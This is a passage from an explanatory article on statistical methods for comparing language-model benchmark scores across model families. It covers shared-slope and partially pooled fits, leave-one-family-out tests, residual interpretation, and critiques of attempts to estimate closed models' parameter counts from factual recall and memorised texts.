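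Across 77 base models from 21 families, three capabilities accounted for about 97% of the variation in scores on a set of common benchmarks, and the first alone accounted for nearly 80%. The first capability is a weighted average of all the benchmarks, including tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, so it measures general capability rather than knowledge alone.

Ruan and colleagues report that fits to models weaker than Llama 2 7B predicted how apparently sudden abilities develop in larger models, and that fits to models weaker than GPT-3.5 predicted GPT-4's results on agent tasks. They estimate S from a model's own scores on standard benchmarks, so they needed GPT-4's scores on those benchmarks before they could predict its agent results. These findings show that scores on some benchmarks predict scores on others, but not that size or compute alone can predict the score of a model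 that hasn't been trained yet.

Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, take on that harder task. They give each family its own intercept for every skill but make all families share the slopes. If D is the number of training tokens, the level of skill k in family f is

skill = α_fk + β_k1 × log(N) + β_k2 × log(D) + β_k3 × log(N) × log(D)

Each benchmark score is then an S-shaped function of a weighted sum of the skills, with a floor at chance. The last term lets the effect of size depend on the amount of training text, so families trained on different numbers of tokens can have different slopes over size. With 30 families, 12 benchmarks and three skills, a basic version has about 150 constants, whereas fitting a separate line for every family and benchmark would take 720.

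In the main test, the fit included only the smallest model from the family being tested, and was used to predict that family's larger models. Sloth's average error was similar to or lower than that of a version without shared skills, and Sloth was often more accurate than fits that used only compute. For some benchmarks, using one intercept for all families worked nearly as well. The results were similar overall when the family's two smallest models were available, which let other methods estimate a slope for each family.

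This success doesn't prove that families have equal slopes, because a slope through two small models is so uncertain that using other families' slope can give better predictions even when that slope is wrong. A very wrong slope can still cause a large error. In the invented data, if only Family B's smallest model were known, the common slope would come entirely from Family A. The prediction for Family B's 10-billion-parameter model would be 50 + 14.4 = 64.4, compared with an actual score of 56.

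Maia Polo and colleagues find that the skill they call reasoning depends mainly on model size, and the one they call knowledge depends strongly on both size and training tokens. But the knowledge skill comes from ARC, HellaSwag and Winogrande, which test school science and common sense, while MMLU, which many researchers use to measure world knowledge, counts towards reasoning. We therefore can't conclude from this result that size matters more for reasoning than for factual recall.

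In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) keep the shared slopes but use partial pooling for the family intercepts, treating them as draws from a normal distribution. They fitted this framework to 285 models from 170 families, using four skills. The family effects on several skills were positively correlated, so a family whose models are good at mathematics for their size tends to be good at logic puzzles too.

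The main practical benefit is a prediction interval for an untested model. The procedure draws plausible values for the constants and the family's intercepts, simulates a score from each draw and reports the range of those scores. A family with few tested models gets a wider interval because its intercepts are less certain. Cai and colleagues also prove that their estimates approach the true values as the number of families grows, assuming the statistical model is correct. Adding more sizes from the same few families would not give that guarantee.

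The framework assumes that families are independent, but some of the families in its data are not. Cai and colleagues count Llama 3 and Llama 3 Instruct as two families, although the second starts from the weights of the first. They do this because the effect of tuning is hard to predict, but counting them separately makes the sample look more informative than it is. Maia Polo and colleagues do the same, but when they test predictions for a base family, they leave its tuned version out of the fit, and vice versa.

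Single-model families are another weakness. With 285 models in 170 families, at least 55 families must have only one model. These families can affect the shared slopes only through comparisons between families, which are biased if larger models tend to come from families with better training recipes.

| Approach | What differs between families | What all families share | What it needs to predict a larger model |
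|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | Level and slope of each capability over compute | The relation between capabilities and scores | That model's scores on other benchmarks |
| Maia Polo and colleagues | Level of each skill | Slopes over size and tokens, and the relation between skills and scores | Usually one smaller model from the family |
| Cai and colleagues | Level of each skill, drawn from a common distribution | The same | Smaller models from the family, to narrow the interval |

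### Leaving out one family at a time

Leaving out a whole family is a harder test than leaving out a single model. In the invented data, a fit with a common slope and a separate intercept for each family has an average error of 4.0 points when one Family B model is left out at a time. When all of Family B is left out, Family A's line predicts 31.6, 38.8 and 46.0 for models that actually scored 50, 53 and 56, an average error of 14.2 points. A paper that reports only the first test would greatly overstate how well its line works for models from new developers.

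Researchers also leave out families to see whether one of them is responsible for a result. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, used this check together with a mixed-effects model. The study measured how well a simple probe of a model's activations predicts its errors, beyond what the model's own confidence reveals. The main comparison covered 17 models from six families, with seven probes per model trained from different random starting points. The regression was

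probe score = slope × log10(N) + family effect + model effect

The model effect is a partially pooled intercept for each model. It prevents the regression from treating seven probes of one model as seven different models. An analysis that treated all 119 probes as independent gave a p-value of about 0.001 for model size, but the mixed-effects regression gave 0.285, which doesn't support an effect of size.

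The evidence for differences between families weakened in the same way. Treating the probes as independent gave a p-value of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹. A permutation test on one average per model, which shuffled the family labels after adjusting for size, gave 0.053. Leaving out families changed this second p-value considerably.

| Families included | p-value for differences between families |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.053 |
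| Without Llama | 0.002 |
| Without Gemma | 0.061 |
| Without GPT-2 | 0.125 |

The full test is not significant at the usual 5% level, and neither are two of the three tests in the table that leave out one family, although Carmichael writes that the result stays significant whichever family is left out. Leaving out a family changes the result partly because fewer models remain. Llama also matters because its probe scores fall from 0.29 at 1 billion parameters to 0.09 at 3 and 8 billion, and such a large difference within one family makes differences between families harder to detect.

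The paper treats these cross-family tests as secondary and bases its causal claim on the Pythia models, which share a training recipe. The Pythia models with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters both scored about 0.11, while the 1-billion-parameter model scored 0.25. Size can't explain that pattern, but the two low-scoring models have the same number of layers and attention heads. This controlled comparison is stronger evidence than the mixed-effects model, although it covers only one family.

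### A recommended order of fits

Each step below gives a result that helps interpret the next, and a paper should report them all.

1. List how the models are related. Keep one version of each base model, and mark any model that developers pruned or distilled from another in the sample.
2. Plot every family separately, and fit a line to each one that has at least three sizes. Report the slopes with intervals, even when they are wide.
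3. Fit family intercepts with a common slope. Use this slope for the average effect of size within families, and report the differences between the families' slopes next to it.
4. Fit one line through all the models, and compare the slopes within and between families. If they differ clearly, use the single line only to describe the sample.
5. Add partial pooling if there are about ten or more families, and include each family's average log size as a predictor.
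6. Leave out each family in turn. Report how far the common slope moves and how large the errors are for the missing family.

With only two or three families, the analysis should stop after the fourth step, except for repeating the fit with each family left out in turn. Shared-skill models such as Sloth are worth the extra work when the aim is prediction and many families have scores on the same benchmarks.

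## Comparing a model with the line and estimating its size

The 10-billion-parameter model of Family B scores 56 on the invented test. Family A's line gives 46.0 for that size, so the model has a residual of +10. Family A's prediction interval at this size is 46.0 ± 11.3, so a new Family A model could also score 56, and the residual doesn't show a clear advantage. A new Family A model would land at least 10 points above or below the line about 7% of the time. On Family B's own line, the 10-billion-parameter model's residual is zero.

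Family A's line shows whether the 10B model does better than another developer's models of the same size. Family B's line shows that it doesn't stand out within its own family. The two smaller Family B models score 18.4 and 14.2 points above Family A's line, outside their prediction intervals of ±13.1 and ±11.8, so whatever raised the 10B model's score probably raised the whole family's scores.

### What a residual can mean

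A positive residual has several possible causes, and each predicts something else that researchers can check.

| Possible cause | What to expect if it is right |
|---|---|
| The skill that the test names | The advantage remains on new questions about the same skill and is smaller on other tests |
| A better training recipe | Other sizes in the family also score above the line, on most tests |
| Contamination | The advantage shrinks on questions written after training, and the model can complete old questions from memory |
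| Test conditions | The advantage changes with the prompt, the thinking mode or the scoring rule |
| Noise | The advantage shrinks on new questions, with no sign that the model memorised the old ones |

If the model was part of the fit, its residual understates how unusual it is. Dividing the residual by (1 − leverage) corrects for this. For the 100B model of Family A, the correction changes the residual from −2.4 to −6.

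The more models a researcher compares with the line, the more will fall far from it by chance. Among 20 new models, about one will fall outside its 95% prediction interval this way. A researcher who picks the largest residual and then looks for an explanation will usually find a skill that seems to explain it.

To separate a skill from a generally better recipe, researchers need residuals on other tests. Kearns found an average correlation of 0.48 between residuals on different tasks. If the scatter is about equal on two tests, a model 12 points above the line on one should be about 6 points above it on the other without any special skill. The part specific to the test of interest is therefore

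specific residual = residual on this test − r × residual on the comparison test

where r is the correlation between the two sets of residuals. A model with residuals of +10 on the test of interest and +12 on the comparison test has a specific residual of about 4.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* uses a similar comparison to look for contamination. AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, took place in February 2025, so only models released later could have trained on its questions. All the models in the comparison came out after MATH-500, an older test. The researchers fitted

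logit(AIME 2025 score) = α + β × logit(MATH-500 score) + γ × new

where "new" is 1 for models released after the competition and 0 for the rest. A positive γ means that newer models do better on AIME 2025 than their MATH-500 scores predict. Across 90 models, γ was positive but not significant (p = 0.15).

This test removes the effect of anything that raises both scores equally, including size. But a recipe that helps more with hard competition problems than with easier ones would also produce a positive γ. And if newer models had memorised more of MATH-500, their inflated MATH-500 scores would hide contamination on AIME 2025.

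### Reading the line backwards

Solving the trend line for N, as in the first section, gives an estimate of a size that a developer hasn't published:

N = 10^((score − intercept) ÷ slope)

Since the score is in the exponent, an error of e points multiplies the estimated size by 10^(e ÷ slope). With Family A's slope of 14.4, a 5-point error changes the estimate by a factor of 2.2, and a 10-point error by a factor of 4.9. On a test with a slope of 6, a 5-point error changes the estimate by a factor of 6.8.

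Family A's line puts Family B's 10B model at about 50 billion parameters, five times its real size, and its 1B model at 19 billion. Family B's better recipe affects these estimates in the same way as extra size would. A family effect can be seen in a model's residual only if the model's size is already known.

Researchers can get an interval for the size by finding every size at which the prediction interval contains the observed score. For a score of 56 on Family A's line, these sizes run from 8 billion to about 690 billion parameters. Even though the line has an R² of 0.94, the upper end of the interval is 86 times the lower end. If the slope isn't significantly different from zero, the interval may have no upper limit.

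### Regressing size on the score

Another method is to fit the line the other way round, with size as the outcome:

log10(N) = c + d × score

Least squares now minimises the errors in log size instead of the errors in score. The new slope d equals R² divided by the slope of the ordinary trend line, so each estimate moves towards the average log size of the models in the fit. If the ordinary line puts a model at 100 times the average size, the model is two powers of ten above the average. With an R² of 0.91, the new slope reduces this distance to 1.82 powers of ten, or about 66 times the average size. With an R² of 0.5, the estimate would be only 10 times the average size.

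Regressing size on score gives a smaller average error than regressing score on size and solving for size, if the unknown model resembles a random draw from the models in the fit. People ask about the size of the most capable closed models because they seem unusually large, so these models don't resemble a random draw. Regressing size on score pulls their estimated sizes towards the average of the open-weight models, which would probably make them look too small. The second method avoids this pull.

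### The first estimates from Incompressible Knowledge Probes

Li's study, the source of the earlier slopes for facts of different obscurity, is the best-known attempt to estimate the sizes of closed models from a trend line. It assumes that arbitrary facts can't be deduced, so a model has to store them. For example, storing a founding year between 1500 and 2025 takes about 9 bits. The number of such facts a model has stored therefore sets a lower limit on its size.

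The first version appeared in April 2026, with 1,400 questions and 89 open-weight models. It used a penalty of one point for each wrong answer. The fitted line was

score = 13.2 + 14.7 × log10(N in billions)

with an R² of 0.917. Read backwards, it gave about 9.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 and 5.3 trillion for Claude Opus 4.6. The 90% prediction interval extended by a factor of three in each direction, which for GPT-5.5 meant about 3 to 29 trillion. The single figure of 9.7 trillion spread on social media.

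### The check and the reply

Benjamin and Lawrence, who published as Sturb and LawrenceC, reran the analysis using Li's code and found two problems that changed the estimates.

The larger one was an undocumented floor. According to the paper, the score for a tier of questions could fall below zero, but the code replaced negative tier scores with zero. Small models often guess wrongly on hard questions, so the floor raised their scores the most. For models below 1 billion parameters, the average score was about 5% with the floor and −39% without it. For models above 500 billion, it was 57% with the floor and 51% without it.

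The floor made the line flatter, so a given difference in score corresponded to a larger difference in estimated size. Ten extra points multiplied the estimated size by 4.8 with the floor and by 2.3 without it. Removing the floor also lowered R² from 0.917 to 0.815 and widened the 90% interval from a factor of 3.0 to a factor of 5.7.

The other problem was the quality of the questions. Benjamin and Lawrence flagged 131 questions as doubtful, of which 86 were about computer scientists who share a name with another researcher and 45 were about places or institutions with ambiguous names. One question asked which country Cape Simpson is in and accepted only Greenland, although Alaska and Antarctica have capes of the same name.

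With both corrections, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval of 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. Neither line was precise. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters, but the original line put it at 3.1 trillion and the corrected one at 0.68 trillion. Benjamin and Lawrence took the gap between the two GPT-5.5 estimates as evidence that the method depends too heavily on arbitrary choices, and they did not present 1.5 trillion as the model's true size.

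Li replied that AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the sizes of closed models. Li said the scoring rule was chosen to maximise R² on open-weight models, although one alternative listed in the reply had a slightly higher R². The table compares the results in the reply with the same calculations from the later revision. The estimates are for GPT-5.5 without thinking mode, which is why the original rule gives 8.8 trillion rather than 9.7 trillion.

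| Points for a wrong answer | Floor at zero | R², reply | Estimate, reply | R², revision | Estimate, revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Makes no difference | 0.908 | 7.6 trillion | 0.910 | 4.7 trillion |
| −0.5 | Yes | 0.920 | 8.3 trillion | 0.935 | 4.6 trillion |
| −0.5 | No | 0.878 | 3.1 trillion | 0.905 | 2.2 trillion |
| −1 | Yes | 0.917 | 8.8 trillion | 0.934 | 4.9 trillion |
| −1 | No | 0.784 | 1.9 trillion | 0.830 | 1.5 trillion |

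R² is a poor guide to which of these estimates to believe. It measures how well a line fits models of known size, nearly all of which have fewer than 1 trillion parameters. Lines that fit these models about equally well can be far apart at several trillion parameters. In the revision, the first and third rows have R² values of 0.910 and 0.905, but one estimate is more than twice the other.

### The revision

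In July 2026, Li published a revision that gives no penalty for wrong answers. Tier scores therefore can't be negative, so a floor has no effect. Li also removed 89 doubtful questions, leaving 1,311, and fitted the line to 93 models. The fit had an R² of 0.910 and gave an estimate of 4.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

The revision presents its uncertainty more openly, and its scoring rule makes it harder to choose a convenient answer. But the interval probably still understates the uncertainty, for three reasons.

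- **Extrapolation.** Only two calibration points lie above 1 trillion parameters, and the largest model has 1.6 trillion. The estimate for GPT-5.5 is about three times that.
- **Excluded models.** Li left out open-weight models that refused far too often or that post-training seemed to have damaged. In a related regression on 100 open-weight models, R² was only 0.815. Closed models can refuse too often as well, so an interval based on well-behaved models may be too narrow for them.
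- **The scoring rule.** The interval doesn't include the effect of choosing another penalty. Going from no penalty to minus two points, with the floor, raises the estimate for Claude Opus 4.7 from 0.54 to 1.5 trillion and lowers the one for GPT-4.1 from 2.2 to 1.3 trillion, which reverses their order.

In the first row of the table, the estimate without a penalty fell from 7.6 to 4.7 trillion between the reply and the revision. According to Li, removing the doubtful questions moved individual estimates by less than 5%, so most of the drop must have another cause, perhaps the different set of calibration models.

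Training can move a single estimate far from a model's real size. Among models of known size, Li's line puts Nemotron-70B, which Nvidia trained further, at about 490 billion parameters, seven times its real size. It puts Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion parameters, at 18 billion. Without thinking mode, the estimates for successive versions of Claude Opus are 892 billion (4.5), 1.3 trillion (4.6), 538 billion (4.7) and 236 billion (4.8). Li attributes the later decline to a growing tendency to refuse and doesn't conclude that Anthropic has been shrinking the model.

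### What survived every check

Benjamin and Lawrence tried to break Li's other results and found that three of them held up:

- Factual recall rises in a straight line with the logarithm of model size.
- At a given size, newer open-weight models recall no more of these facts than older ones.
- In mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predict recall better than active parameters do.

For the second result, they added separate terms for developers and for model families, removed the models that had defined the tiers, and tried the scores with and without the floor. The effect of release date always stayed within 0.4 points per month of zero. All three results also hold in the revision.

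The straight-line trend is more robust than its slope. Benjamin and Lawrence report that scores with the floor rise by about 15 points per tenfold increase in size in every reasonable subset of models. Without the floor, their fit has a slope of about 28 points.

These results concern open-weight models whose sizes are known, so they don't depend on extending the line. The estimates for closed models depend on extending it and on assuming that closed models follow the same trend.

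### Estimates from memorised texts

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* estimates a model's size from its recall of popular texts rather than obscure facts. It uses 37 texts that nearly every developer's training data should contain, such as *Alice in Wonderland*, the Bible and the US Constitution. The model is given 4 to 24 consecutive words from a text and has to produce the next one. Larger models get more of these words right.

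The study combines 444 accuracy measurements per model into one index, z, chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. It then regresses size on this index, as in the second method above. For 19 dense open-weight models with 8 to 405 billion parameters, the result was

N in billions = 41.2 × e^(0.62 × z)

with an R² of 0.95. When the researcher left out one model at a time, every estimate was within a factor of two of the real size. This check is somewhat generous, because the two largest models are both Hermes models with 405 billion parameters, and leaving out one keeps the other in the fit.

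For other models, the study gives only a lower bound on size. It first halves the estimate from the formula to get one lower bound. It then compares the model, text by text, with each dense model of known size. If the unknown model is significantly more accurate than a 111-billion-parameter model, for example, 111 billion becomes a second lower bound. The study reports the higher of the two.

All 16 mixture-of-experts models in the study were at least as large as their lower bounds. But the bounds ranged from 11% to 86% of the real size, so a bound is a poor guide to a model's size. Halving the estimate was necessary because the formula gave 302 billion parameters for WizardLM-2 8x22B, which has 176 billion.

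The table compares the bounds for four closed models with Li's revised estimates.

| Model | Lower bound from memorised texts | Li's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 433 billion | 1.3 trillion |
| GPT-5.3 | 217 billion | 1.1 trillion |
| GPT-5.4 | 111 billion | 1.1 trillion |
| GPT-4.1 | 111 billion | 2.2 trillion |

The two sets of numbers don't contradict each other, because a lower bound can be far below the real size. GPT-4.1 is the most doubtful case because its bound is only 5% of Li's estimate, a wider gap than for any of the 16 models of known size. GPT-4.1 also guesses freely, and its estimate falls to 1.2 trillion with a penalty of one point, so the revised figure may well be too high.

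If GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 are both mixture-of-experts models, one could be several times the size of the other and still have the same bound. Their equal bounds therefore don't imply that OpenAI has stopped making its models larger, which the study suggests as a possible explanation.

The method has an advantage with cautious models, because the texts are well known and the model only has to supply the next word. From Claude 3.5 Haiku to Claude Haiku 4.5, the lower bound rose from 35 to 49 billion parameters, while the score on Li's questions fell from 54.3% to 47.1%. The method would fail if a developer trained a model not to reproduce well-known texts.

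### Extending the line to larger models

Estimating the size of GPT-5.5 requires extending a line beyond the models it was fitted to. Researchers do the same when they forecast how large a model must be to reach a certain score. Hoffmann, Li and colleagues (2021; a different Li) made such a forecast in *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models*, using six models from DeepMind's Gopher family. The models had 44 million to 280 billion parameters and were trained on the same text.

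The four tests involve predicting how a story is likely to continue (HellaSwag), choosing how to do an everyday task (PIQA), identifying the person or thing a sentence refers to (WinoGrande) and inferring people's feelings and intentions (Social IQa). The slopes in the table come from a least-squares fit to the published scores.

| Test | Score at 44 million | Score at 280 billion | Human score | Slope per tenfold | Published size needed for human score |
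|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 28.0 | 79.1 | 95 | 14.2 | 1.4 trillion |
| PIQA | 62.6 | 80.5 | 95 | 4.8 | 102 trillion |
| WinoGrande | 51.3 | 71.1 | 94 | 5.7 | Over 2,000 trillion |
| Social IQa | 42.0 | 50.2 | 84 | 2.1 | Over 10^18 |

The same fit reproduces the first three sizes closely, but for Social IQa it gives about 10^27 parameters. The published figure is probably in billions of parameters. The line is so flat that the estimate has little practical meaning whether or not that is the unit.

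Even for PIQA, the size estimate is very uncertain. With six models, the 95% interval for the size at which the line reaches 95% runs from 2.3 trillion to about 3 × 10^18 parameters. The interval also assumes that the trend is straight, but the residuals are negative for the two smallest models, positive for the next three and negative for the largest, which suggests a curve that levels off.

Scores from later models provide a partial check. A 530-billion-parameter model from another group did no better than the line predicts for its size. It scored 80.2% on HellaSwag, where the line predicts 88.7%, and 73% on WinoGrande, where the line predicts 73.1%. But OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 lists scores of 95.3% on HellaSwag, about the human score, and 87.5% on WinoGrande. According to the Gopher line, a model would need about 170 trillion parameters to reach that WinoGrande score. OpenAI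 hasn't published GPT-4's size, but 170 trillion is about 100 times the size of the largest model that Li used for calibration.

GPT-4 was given a few worked examples before each question, but these can explain only a small part of the difference, since 64 examples raised Gopher's WinoGrande score from 71.1% to 74.6%. Better training is the more likely explanation. Hoffmann and colleagues already had evidence that training could have this effect, because an 11-billion-parameter model trained on commonsense questions had beaten Gopher by more than 10 points on all four tests.

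The forecast was presented as a reason to look for methods other than increasing model size, and later results are consistent with that advice. It would have been badly wrong as a prediction of when models would reach human scores. A line fitted to one model family can only estimate the score of a larger model trained with the same recipe.

The study also shows that an extrapolated score may not measure what the benchmark's name suggests. When the models were given only the possible answers, their scores still rose with size, by 8.6 points per tenfold increase on HellaSwag and 3.4 on PIQA. These slopes are more than half as steep as those measured with the question included. Larger models were better at spotting which answer sounded right, so an extrapolated score includes that improvement too.

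### Attainable upper boundaries

An average line can also be misleading when the sample contains many versions of the same base models. If people upload hundreds of badly tuned versions, the line falls, and an ordinary model then has a positive residual. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* instead estimates what the best current post-training can achieve. For each amount of pretraining compute, it estimates the score that 98% of models don't exceed, and calls the resulting curve a capability boundary.

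The boundary is an S-curve over z, the base-10 logarithm of compute:

boundary = y₀ + L × σ(a + b × z)

Here y₀ is the floor, L is the distance from floor to ceiling, and a and b set the position and steepness of the curve. The study fits the curve with a rule that penalizes a point above it 49 times as heavily as a point equally far below it (0.98 ÷ 0.02), so only about 2% of the points end up above the curve. Least squares would instead put the curve through the middle of the points.

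The researchers used about 5,000 existing results from the Open LLM Leaderboard and tested another 2,400 models. They estimate that models pretrained with 10^24 operations can reach 56% on MMLU-Pro and 54% on the hardest MATH problems. To see whether such estimates last, they fitted the boundary of attainable scores to models from one period and checked it on models from the next.

On four of six tests, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA, the share of new models below the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. An error of 2 points can still double the share of models above the boundary, from 2% to 4%. Taking compute into account reduced the average error across all six tests only moderately, from 3.6 points with a flat boundary to 2.2 with the S-curve.

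The best score that models of a given size could reach on the MATH problems changed over time. A separate fit, which uses model size and release date, estimates this score for models with 13 billion parameters at the start and end of the period the data covers.

| Test | Earliest models | Latest models |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest MATH problems | 3% | 94% |
| MMLU-Pro | 15% | 52% |

The study concludes that knowledge-heavy tests still depend on size, while small models can now come close to the top in mathematics. But the MMLU-Pro boundary for small models also rose a good deal, so size isn't the only limit on that test. In mathematics, a score of 94% leaves larger models little room to show an advantage. On the logit scale, the estimated effect of size among the latest models is larger for MATH (0.76) than for MMLU-Pro (0.47).

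A model's distance from the boundary means something different from its residual. A model well below the boundary has probably gained less from its pretraining than others have, and better tuning might help. This may be true even of a model on the average line. A model above the boundary needs an explanation, such as an unusually good recipe or contamination.

Using a boundary to infer compute from a score gives a lower limit instead of a best estimate. A model that scores 56% on MMLU-Pro probably used at least 10^24 operations of pretraining compute, unless it was trained better than almost every model in the sample. The MATH boundary is much less useful for this because it rises steadily over time, so the compute that a given score requires keeps falling.

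Estimating a boundary takes far more data than estimating an average line. With 100 models at a given level of compute, only about two lie above the boundary, and with five or ten models, the estimate is little more than the highest score. Contamination also affects a boundary more than an average line, because models that have trained on the test questions tend to be among the highest scorers. For a small sample of carefully chosen models, an average line with a prediction interval is still the better comparison.
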